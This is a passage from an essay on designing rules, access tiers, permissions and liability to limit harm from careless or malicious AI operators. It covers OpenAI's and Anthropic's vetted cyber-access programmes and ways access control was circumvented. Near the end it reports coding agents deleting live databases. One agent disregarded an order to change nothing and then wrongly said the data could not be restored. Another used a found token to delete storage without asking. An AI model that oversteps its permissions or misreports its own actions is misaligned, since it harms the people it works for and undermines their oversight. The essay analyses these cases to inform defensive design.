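# Designing institutions that limit the harm careless or malicious operators can do with AI

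## Who operates AI systems and how an institution can limit the harm they do

The operator of an AI system is the person or organisation that runs it and decides which files, accounts and people it may reach. Most operators mean no harm, but some take less care than the risk requires, and a few want to do damage or accept it in pursuit of another goal. Lawmakers, companies, insurers and courts can use rules, contracts and checks to keep the damage small in all these cases, but they have to do so without knowing most of the operators. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, at least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems by early 2026, and most of the risk management around those systems was still voluntary.

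### From developer to user

A medical clinic might use an AI agent to book appointments. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database. The clinic's agent reads patients' messages, looks for a free slot in the calendar and sends a confirmation. A developer trained the underlying model and controls the original copy. A cloud host owns the computers that run the model. The clinic is the operator because its manager connected the agent to the calendar and decided whether it may also cancel appointments, open medical notes or text every patient on the list. The receptionist and the patients are the users, who give the agent its day-to-day instructions.

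In practice, a software firm often sits between the developer and the clinic, selling a finished booking product with many of the permissions already set. European law calls such a firm a "downstream provider", which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes as a provider that integrates an AI model into a system. The vendor and the clinic then share the operator's decisions, and each may assume the other has considered them. A developer that runs its own model, in a chat service for example, is also an operator. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model without the developer knowing.

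Other texts define "operator" differently. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, the term covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, as listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this broad term allows common provisions for all of them, while particular duties still depend on the role. Under the Act, the developer and the clinic are both operators, and the clinic is specifically a deployer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly in its documents, for the businesses and individuals who build on its models, as distinct from the users who talk to what they build. Below, an operator is whoever decides what the system can access or act on.

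Experts who have considered where controls belong along this chain tend to favour the developer's end. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 participants. For each of 24 risks, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable the actor was and how responsible it was for dealing with the risk. Users and the affected public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but the affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most. Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. The paper concludes that, for the gravest risks, anything deployers or end users do would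 come too late or on too small a scale.

These are opinions, and the responsibility score mixes who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose failure lets the harm through. This matters most for the cloud host. The panel gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility, which seems fair as a judgement about blame. But a host could act as a gatekeeper, preventing harm it doesn't cause by refusing service to a customer. The developer has power over every clinic at once but knows very little about any of them, and only the clinic knows whether its booking agent has a legitimate reason to read the medical notes.

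### Carelessness and malice

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. They don't list carelessness separately, because it is a person's failure to guard against a malfunction rather than something the system does. If a patient writes "cancel my Friday" and the clinic's AI agent clears the clinic's whole Friday, the agent has malfunctioned. The clinic was careless to give the agent the power to clear a day without asking anyone.

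Careless operators respond to defaults, training and cost. The clinic's manager will probably keep whatever settings the product came with, so a vendor does more for safety by shipping it with narrow permissions than by sending a long manual. A short course for the receptionist helps a bit, and a lower insurance premium for clinics that keep backups might help more. These measures don't influence a malicious operator, who will change the default, skip the course and never apply for the insurance. Malicious operators look for the weakest point and adapt when somebody closes it. Security analyses by AI companies, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, indicate that criminals and groups with ties to states already use AI tools in cyber operations.

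Let pᵢ be the chance that a careless operator stumbles into route i to harm, and hᵢ the harm that follows. The expected harm from carelessness is the sum p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … over all the routes, and closing any route removes its term. If there are ten equally likely and equally harmful routes, closing nine cuts the expected harm by 90 per cent. A malicious operator chooses his route, so the harm he can do depends on the best one still open, and closing nine out of ten may delay him by only an afternoon.

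Partial barriers do stop some malicious operators, because many have little time or skill and give up after a few obstacles. Careless operators also find ways around barriers, but they do so to avoid inconvenience. If the safe setting adds four clicks to every booking, somebody at the front desk will soon find a way around it.

Careless and malicious operators are often hard to tell apart from outside. A clinic that asks for access to its entire patient database may be run by someone too busy to specify the fields, or by someone who plans to sell the data. An honest operator can also become dishonest or have a password stolen. So the institution has to limit harm before anyone knows which kind of operator it is dealing with.

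### Popper, Hume and Madison

Political philosophers have faced the same problem with governments. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (Popper, 1945) asks how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". Such rulers closely resemble malicious or careless AI operators. Popper argued that Plato had put political thought on the wrong track by asking who should rule. Nobody disputes answers like "the best" or "the wisest", but they settle nothing because actual rulers often fall short. *The open society and its enemies revisited* (Popper, 1988), published in *The Economist*, gives a modest answer for the state, which is a constitution that lets a majority vote the government out. Popper called this procedure very imperfect but the best so far invented.

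Popper argued that Plato's question of who should rule assumes that whoever holds power can do more or less as he likes, so the only thing left to settle is who gets it. He called this the theory of unchecked sovereignty. He thought it was factually false, because even a tyrant depends on his secret police and has to make concessions to keep them. He also thought it was incoherent as a principle, because the wisest ruler may decide that the best man should rule instead, the best man may decide that the majority should, and the majority may vote for a tyrant. The factual objection applies quite well to AI. An operator normally depends on a developer, a host and a payment company, and an institution can place a check at each of these points. The argument is weaker for models with open weights, because their operators depend less on other companies.

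Applied to AI, the question changes from "which operators deserve trust?" to "how much can any operator do before someone stops them?" The first question still arises, because a developer who turns customers away after an identity check is selecting operators. Popper thought no institution could be relied on to pick good leaders, which is a reason to vet customers while expecting the vetting to fail fairly often. He also thought good design needed good people, and compared institutions to fortresses, which need both a sound plan and a sound garrison. He expected citizens to correct their institutions by criticism, much as scientists correct theories, a theme throughout the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry. That expectation is harder to maintain when nobody can undo the harm.

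Two centuries before Popper, David Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) cited a maxim of political writers that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his private interest. The designer then arranges matters so that this interest leads each man to serve the public. Hume found it strange that a maxim should be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He argued that people are more honest on their own than in groups. Honour restrains an individual, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever advances the common cause. And when a body decides by majority vote, self-interest need only sway the majority for the whole body to act as though no member cared about the public.

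Many AI operators are organisations, which can be careless even when the people in them are decent. For example, a clinic's staff might leave an AI agent with far broader permissions than it needs for a year, because narrowing them would take an afternoon and staff are thanked for keeping the queue short.

Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim from Hume's essay, and the American founders designed institutions around it. James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, an essay defending the proposed United States constitution, observed that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and proposed giving each department of government the means to resist the others and its members a personal motive to use them. He also argued that the members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members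 of another, and should not depend on them for their pay. An inspector of AI systems who is paid by the company under inspection falls short of that standard.

Madison also wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. A developer that polices its customers has begun the first task. Somebody still has to police the developer, which runs its own models and may compete with the customers it can cut off. Madison had doubts about an absolute veto, too. He feared it might not be used with "the requisite firmness" on ordinary occasions and might be treacherously abused on extraordinary ones. A developer's right to disconnect any customer at will has both faults, because it is too drastic to use on a clinic that set its permissions carelessly and tempting to use against a rival. Smaller powers, such as suspending one permission or slowing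 an account down, are more likely to be used when they should be.

### Whether rules for knaves produce knaves

The main objection to designing institutions around people who behave badly is that this can make others behave badly too. People who are treated as suspects may lose their own motivation to behave well, and if an institution sets a penalty for bad behaviour, they may decide that the behaviour is worth the penalty.

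The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract did not specify what would happen in that case. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four made no change. The fine was a little under three dollars, which was less than a babysitter earned in an hour, and the monthly fee was about 380 dollars. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

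Lateness went up. The centre-by-centre figures average out as follows.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is about information. Before the fine, parents didn't know how an owner would react to repeated lateness, and she might have expelled the child. The fine gave them reason to believe that nothing worse would happen. They tested this over three or four weeks, met no other reaction, and still knew it after the fine was removed. The paper's title suggests another explanation, that the fine turned a teacher's favour into a service on sale. We can't tell from the number of late pickups which explanation is right, but they have different implications for a designer.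 If the problem was information, the centres' mistake was to announce a small penalty as though it were the whole penalty, and they could have told parents that expulsion remained possible. If parents stopped feeling obliged to be on time, a better schedule of penalties wouldn't restore that feeling.

Gneezy and Rustichini did not claim that every fine backfires, and they said a very large one would presumably stop anyone from being late. They studied a mild offence that was certain to be detected, at ten centres in one part of one city. Later researchers described the same situation to survey respondents and found that fines reduced lateness, as one would ordinarily expect, though survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour. The effect is a risk to check for when designing penalties, but it is a poor reason to abandon them.

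The experiment also differs from most of what an institution would do to an AI operator. The day-care centres fined parents for being late but left them free to do it, whereas restricting an agent's permissions removes the option. If a clinic's agent can't delete records, the clinic can't get it to delete them by paying a fine. So the Haifa result applies mostly to fines and damages, which a large company may come to treat as a running cost, and much less to restrictions on permissions.

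Hume's own caveat suggests a reply. If the maxim is false of most people, a rule based on it need not imply a judgment about anyone. Banks commonly require every employee to get a second signature on a large payment, and few employees take offence, because the rule depends on the size of the payment. An institution can likewise set strict limits on what an operator has the power to do and leave the rest to trust. Within those limits, the clinic arranges its bookings as it likes, and nobody reads its messages to judge the manager's character.

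The reply covers permissions better than monitoring. Constant monitoring feels like suspicion, even if the policy calls it something else. Well-meaning but careless operators are the ones who might admit a mistake, so an institution that makes them feel like suspects could lose some of its best information.

### Instruments, by when they act

Before an operator can use a model, its developer or host decides whether to serve them at all, and sometimes which version they get. This control over access is the natural defence against malice, since it acts before a malicious operator has anything to work with. It does almost nothing about carelessness, because a careless clinic with a real address and licence passes every identity check.

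Permissions and monitoring work during use. Permissions limit what the agent can access, and they suit carelessness well because they keep working when no one is paying attention. A malicious operator who sets his own permissions won't restrict himself, so limits on him have to come from the developer or the host, in a form he can't switch off. Monitoring means that people or software check the system's activity for signs of trouble and can intervene. Its value depends on speed. A warning that comes an hour after the agent has emptied the calendar is soon enough if there is a backup, but the same delay makes the warning useless if the agent has spent that hour sending out test results.

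Throughout, outside inspectors examine the developer, and perhaps the larger operators, to check whether the other controls exist and work as claimed. Inspectors rarely stop a particular act, but without them the public has only the company's word that permissions are enforced and that somebody reads the alerts.

Liability applies after the harm, when a court orders someone to pay, either because they took less than reasonable care (negligence) or regardless of how much care they took (strict liability). It prevents harm only when operators take more care because they expect to have to pay, which depends on their thinking a court will find them and having something to lose. Clinics mostly meet both conditions, while a fraudster working under a false name meets neither.

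How far each instrument can help depends on the operator, and also on whether anybody can put the harm right.

| | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Careless operator | Safe defaults and narrow permissions; monitoring, with backups; liability for the remaining cost. Example: the agent wipes Friday's appointments. | Permissions that block the action or require a second person's approval; inspection beforehand. Liability helps only by making the operator careful in advance. Example: the agent texts a diagnosis to the wrong family. |
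| Malicious operator | Identity checks; monitoring with a quick cut-off; liability, if a court can find the culprit and the culprit can pay. Example: a fake clinic collects deposits by card, which the bank can refund. | Refusal of access; limits that the operator cannot change. Monitoring helps only if it stops the act in time. Example: a fake clinic gathers patients' records and publishes them. |

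The bottom right cell holds the gravest cases, such as help with a biological weapon. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophe (something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses) from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21 per cent on average if current practice continued. The figure fell to 12 per cent if governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The size of the drop means little, because the figures are only beliefs and each expert imagined a different package of measures. Still, it is striking that the experts, on average, expected more than half of the risk to remain with measures in place.

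A designer usually can't tell which row of the table applies. The column is easier to determine because it depends mostly on the action. Whoever the operator is, a deleted calendar can be restored from a backup, but a published medical record can't be made private again. So it makes sense to sort an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them, and to put the heaviest controls on the irreversible ones for every operator. The clinic's agent could then move appointments unsupervised, but would need a person's approval before sending out anything from the medical notes. Some actions are hard to sort. Cancelling an appointment is reversible for a patient who wanted a routine check, but may not be for one who needed to see a doctor that afternoon.

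## Deciding who may use a capable system

An identity check achieves very little for a model with open weights, because anyone who fails it can download the model instead. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named and defended an alternative in which the developer keeps the model on computers that customers can't access directly. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, so they can use the model without getting a copy of it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

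### Keeping the model and selling its use

AI researchers who worried about misuse used to argue mainly about which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane thought partial publication was a poor control, citing Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers feared offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't get any replies without that code, but those who found a substitute online had a working chatbot that could still give offensive ones. People who have instructions for making or running something tend to know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like.

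A developer that withholds the model itself can set what Shevlane calls use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures. If a developer doesn't want its model diagnosing patients, it could remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model worse at reading messages to a clinic. It could instead ask customers how they plan to use the model and refuse those who want diagnoses. Either way, the developer also has to stop customers from altering or rebuilding the model, since a customer who can retrain it can remove the refusals.

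The developer can then refuse a customer, cut one off later, cap the number of requests, or change the rules when a use turns out worse than expected. The power to cut off access is probably the most valuable, because nobody forecasts the uses of a new model very well. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, allowed customers to use its GPT-3 model to extract keywords from a text, banned using it for spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. A company that sells access has good reason not to release its model even if it isn't worried about misuse, so the arrangement doesn't prove that the company is cautious.

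Structured access also has running costs. The developer has to maintain servers, guard the model against theft, and watch for customers who collect its answers to train an imitation. Somebody also has to judge applications for access. Many university labs can't afford this, and Shevlane suggests a shared hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access. Structured access doesn't work for some products. A self-driving car, for example, has to work without a reliable connection, so its software has to run in the car.

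### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Structured access is hard to apply to cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A working attack on a known flaw lets a defender check that a repair holds, but it also lets a criminal break into computers that lack the repair. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the response depends on the customer's level of access. The user asks for a demonstration attack on a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary customer, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a customer with trusted access, it writes a deliberately vulnerable server and an attack on it, but still refuses to run the attack against a live address. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that.

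OpenAI launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added higher tiers in April for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it reorganised the programme into two approved tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's name for all its security products.

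Security teams apply to OpenAI for access. Individuals must be at least 18 and verify their identity, while a company's administrator applies through the company's account. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its planned work and the account it will use. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, and a commercial contract does not guarantee access.

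Customers also agree to use the models only on systems they own or have permission to test, and not to share their access with outsiders. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in.

Approval does not by itself turn on the looser settings. An administrator has to enable them for particular staff or a particular project, and in the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user also has to turn them on before making a request. An analyst who forgets this last step gets the cautious behaviour, but the step does not stop a malicious analyst from turning the looser settings on.

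By late November 2026 the scheme had these levels.

| Level | Who can have it | What the customer must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing beyond an ordinary account | Code review, patching and general defence, with normal refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity, a defensive purpose and a secure account | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, for work such as malware analysis |
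| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | The same, plus authorised work that needs advanced testing | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | A verified security set-up, with requests from approved network addresses | A specialist model for finding and exploiting flaws |

OpenAI announced the last of these on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale, and offered it first to a small group of Red customers, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported. Blue customers don't automatically get looser settings on stronger models. They get them on GPT-6 Astra only inside an organisation that also holds Red, and on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only if Red is switched on too.

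Most of the extra help with attacks comes with Red access. OpenAI tested how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary customers and 2.0 per cent for Blue customers. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI wrote this test and filled it with difficult requests, so it measures very little of the everyday defensive work that Blue is for. Still, the gap suggests concentrating the vetting effort on Red, because a fraudster would gain nearly all of this kind of help there and little of it from Blue.

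The scheme is weakest where OpenAI can't see what customers are doing. Some customers have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI stores no record of their requests, and others reach the model through another company's platform. In April, OpenAI warned that both groups might face limits on its more permissive models, according to Botcrawl, a security blog. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero data retention, and customers with that arrangement must set up a separate safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved partners may also build the cyber models into products and services for their own clients, so OpenAI relies on the partners to know who those clients are.

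Even complete records wouldn't show whether a customer has permission to attack the server named in a request, because that depends on a contract between the customer and the server's owner. OpenAI asks for a legal attestation, and with GPT-6 Cyber it added checks that the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do. These measures help keep an honest customer's work within authorised limits, but someone with a forged letter of permission could get past them.

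### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, whose members it chose itself. It launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026) and gave members access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The twelve launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*, and Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in credits to cover the members' use.

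The aim was to give defenders a head start. By early June, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

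Members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more by scanning open-source software. By October, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey. These figures count flaws found, and attackers can exploit a flaw until someone repairs it. A head start therefore helps defenders only to the extent that they finish patching before it ends. Anthropic said in June that finding flaws was becoming less of a bottleneck than checking and patching them.

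In June, Anthropic also released a more restricted version, Claude Fable 5, to the public (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and that only customers in a trusted access programme can use Mythos. The company doesn't need to build a weaker model for the public, but preventing misuse then depends on the safeguards and on the decision about who may use the model without Fable's safeguards.

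On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the terms. Defense Access covers incident investigation and malware analysis, and is open to company security teams and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and is open only to organisations. Approval may take a few weeks, and Anthropic gives qualifying applicants Defense Access while they wait. It still blocks Red Team customers from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews those applicants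 with the US government, and has moved existing Glasswing members into this tier.

Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. Without programme access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none; the model completed 34 and failed the other 16 because of its own limits. As with OpenAI's scheme, access widens most at the tier for authorised attacks. However, ten challenges are a small sample, and Anthropic ran the test on its own product.

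*Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the directory TrustList, dates the next version to 9 November. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that verified US public-sector teams could use it in a government region of Amazon's cloud by the end of that month. OpenAI had started with automated checks and then added stricter tiers, while Anthropic had started with a hand-picked group and then opened tiers that were easier to join. The two companies ended up with similar sets of tiers, which is mild evidence that the design suits the problem, though they compete for the same customers and may have copied each other.

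### What a check costs and what it buys

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a capable model and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and refuses 2 per cent of the honest ones. Ten malicious applicants get access, and the developer turns away 1,998 honest people.

The check has reduced the malicious share of customers from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. But only 90 of the 2,088 people it refused were malicious, so a refusal is weak evidence that an applicant is malicious. If a developer reported every refused applicant to the police, 96 per cent of the reports would be wrong.

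Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how the average harm a malicious customer does, H, compares with the value an honest customer gets from access, V. The developer has three options.

- Serve everyone: 99,900V − 100H
- Serve those who pass the check: 97,902V − 10H
- Serve no one: 0

The check beats open access when 90H is greater than 1,998V, which means H is more than about 22 times V. It beats serving no one when 10H is less than 97,902V, which means H is less than about 9,790 times V. If access is worth 1,000 dollars to an honest customer, the check is the best option for harms between roughly 22,000 dollars and 9.8 million dollars per malicious customer. Below that range, honest customers lose more than the check saves by preventing harm, even before counting what the check costs to run. Above it, the ten malicious customers who still get access do more harm than honest customers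 gain, so the developer should withhold the model or find a much better check.

Many frauds and break-ins probably fall inside the range, but help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people doesn't. For harm of that kind, the average matters less than whether anyone gets in. If each of the 100 malicious applicants has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000. To be 90 per cent sure of keeping them all out, an identity check would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one, and it's hard to imagine a check that good.

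Tiers make the trade easier to accept because a person refused the top tier can still use the ordinary model and so loses less than V. They also limit the demanding checks to the few people who need them. Suppose 2,000 of the honest customers and all ten malicious ones apply for a higher tier, and a second check has the same error rates as the first. One malicious customer passes and 40 honest ones are refused. This works only if the second check uses different evidence, because all ten malicious customers may pass both checks if both rely on the same forged passports.

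A developer can estimate the 2 per cent figure fairly easily by reviewing a sample of refusals. The 90 per cent figure is much harder to estimate, because the check missed the malicious customers who got in. The number of malicious applicants is also a guess. The developer should therefore distrust its estimate of how well the check works, and choose the tier's powers on the assumption that some of its members are frauds.

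### Three ways access control has failed

In April 2026, the month Glasswing began, unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment. The same weakness exists wherever a developer vets an organisation but the organisation's staff and suppliers use the account, because the developer may not know about some of them. A list of approved network addresses does little to stop an intruder working inside an approved environment, since the intruder's address is on the list. Hardware keys help more because they tie each login to a person holding a particular device. The developer could also ask an applicant to name its contractors, and refuse access to any that don't need it.

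Anthropic reported fraudulent accounts in February 2026, before Glasswing existed. False accounts weaken checks on applicants because someone who is refused can apply again under another name. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, a malicious applicant who makes seven independent attempts is more likely than not to get in. False accounts also weaken limits on use. Shevlane recommends capping each user's requests to defend against people who copy a model by collecting its answers, but someone with 100 accounts can make 100 times as many requests. Developers therefore have to look for connections between accounts, such as a shared payment card, which requires keeping some records.

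The June 2026 case is different because the disruption reportedly began with a government. After Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, the United States reportedly issued a directive on foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic reportedly responded by shutting both off for everyone. Without the directive's text, it's hard to say whether it required a complete shutdown or Anthropic chose one. If the reports are right, honest customers lost access because of a rule that didn't apply to them. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 on 21 August, when it published *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

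One possible explanation is that a developer can sort customers only by facts it has collected. An identity check may establish that a customer is a real person without recording their citizenship. If a rule about citizenship arrives at short notice, the quickest way to obey it is to refuse everyone. Anthropic later offered Mythos 5.2 in a government cloud region that takes account of nationality from the start. US citizens operate the region, and it accepts work that falls under American arms-export rules. Separate regions like this would let a developer obey a similar order without cutting off every customer, though foreign defenders would still lose access.

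### The case against gating

Restrictions on security tools are most likely to hurt defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers complained Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Independent researchers are in the worst position, because neither company lets individuals apply for its tier for authorised attacks. Defenders who can apply wait a few weeks for approval, a delay that criminals don't face.

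The developers' main reply is that precise safeguards are difficult to build. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that no developer the company knew of had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally, and promised to admit more organisations in the meantime. OpenAI retrained its cyber model after approved researchers complained of persistent refusals, and its *Daybreak* page announces a billion dollars in credits for defenders. The retraining answers the complaint for Red members. The credits help a hospital or water company that can't afford the service, but not a researcher who isn't eligible to apply. Individuals would be better served by a route into the higher tier through a sponsor, such as a university or a software project, that accepts responsibility for their work.

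Critics can also object that private companies are choosing which firms gain an advantage. Glasswing's launch partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had no access to Mythos at first. OpenAI's criterion of strengthening the wider security field is vague enough to favour applicants that are already large. Shevlane anticipated the general complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Developers could then apply those rules to each applicant, as shops apply the legal drinking age to each customer.

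Shevlane also argued that publishing a model distributes power less evenly than it seems to, because people gain the freedom to use the model without gaining any say in how others use it. Some tools also mostly help people who are already powerful. If handcuffs became widely available, for example, the police would still make the arrests. The comparison is less convincing for hacking tools, since one person with no official standing can do a lot of good or harm with them. His point about outside rules is stronger, but the developers have done little to act on it. The US government's part in Anthropic's top tier gives one government a voice in the decision, which does little for a foreign bank that needs the same tools.

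Gating also makes defenders dependent on a supplier that can withdraw the service, sometimes for routine reasons. OpenAI, for example, will remove the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview from its programming interface on 1 February 2027, and customers who built tools on it have to move before then. A sudden shut-off during an attack would be far worse. The usual remedy is a second supplier, and competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes one available to organisations that can pass both companies' checks. But Amazon's Bedrock service carries cyber models from both developers, so a customer who uses Bedrock for both could lose them together.

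## Limiting what a careless operator can break

Nearly everyone who passes an identity check is honest, but some will still connect an agent to the wrong database, or give it a password that gives access to far more than they realise. An institution can't screen these people out, so it has to limit the damage from their mistakes and make sure somebody can repair it.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts its customers' code. By his account on X, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would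 separate test databases from live ones automatically.

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the agent, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, for routine work in a test copy of the system. The agent found that a credential didn't match, according to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Without asking first, it found an access token, a kind of password for software, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data at Railway, the company's cloud host.

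An AI coding agent running Claude deleted the database of a startup, PocketOS, in nine seconds. Railway let a single call wipe a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume (TechSpot, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*). PocketOS was down for 30 hours (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*), and its founder, Crane, said the newest backup he could recover was three months old (globalcommunityweekly, *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says*). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that he eventually got the data back, but warns that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own, possibly unreliable, explanation.

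Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He had some incentive to do so, since the token was his company's, but the details support him. A narrower token, a confirmation step or a backup stored elsewhere would each have limited the same bad guess to a minor problem. Lemkin's case is simpler, because he gave the agent an instruction that it was still able to ignore.

### What each limit costs

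The most basic measure is to give an agent only the permissions its task needs. Setting these permissions takes an engineer's time, and the agent gets stuck when the task changes, so staff are tempted to widen its access. The agent's actual permissions may also differ from those on paper. PocketOS hadn't realised what its token could do, and an agent that can read a folder can use any password left there.

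Separating test from live systems means giving each its own accounts and passwords, so that a wrong command in one can't affect the other. The operator has to pay for a second copy of the system and keep it up to date. Some faults appear only with real data, so developers keep connecting the two systems, intending the connection to be temporary.

Limits on spending and on the rate of actions stop an agent from repeating a mistake all night. They don't prevent a single call from deleting everything unless they limit the number of records affected rather than the number of commands. A cap of 100 records an hour would have blocked both deletions, though it would also block a legitimate bulk update until someone raised the cap.

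Backups should be kept in an account that the agent's passwords can't be used to log in to, and somebody should practise restoring them. The host can also hold deleted data for a week before erasing it, so that deletions can be undone during that time. This takes some extra storage and reduces privacy, because the operator keeps data that a customer may have asked it to erase.

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the tightness of these limits should depend on the possible harm, the uncertainty, how easily someone can reverse the action and how likely anyone is to notice a failure. An agent that only summarises logs needs few limits.

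### The price of one wrong command

An online shop has 50,000 customer records and uses an agent to make about 100 address changes a day. Assume the following costs:

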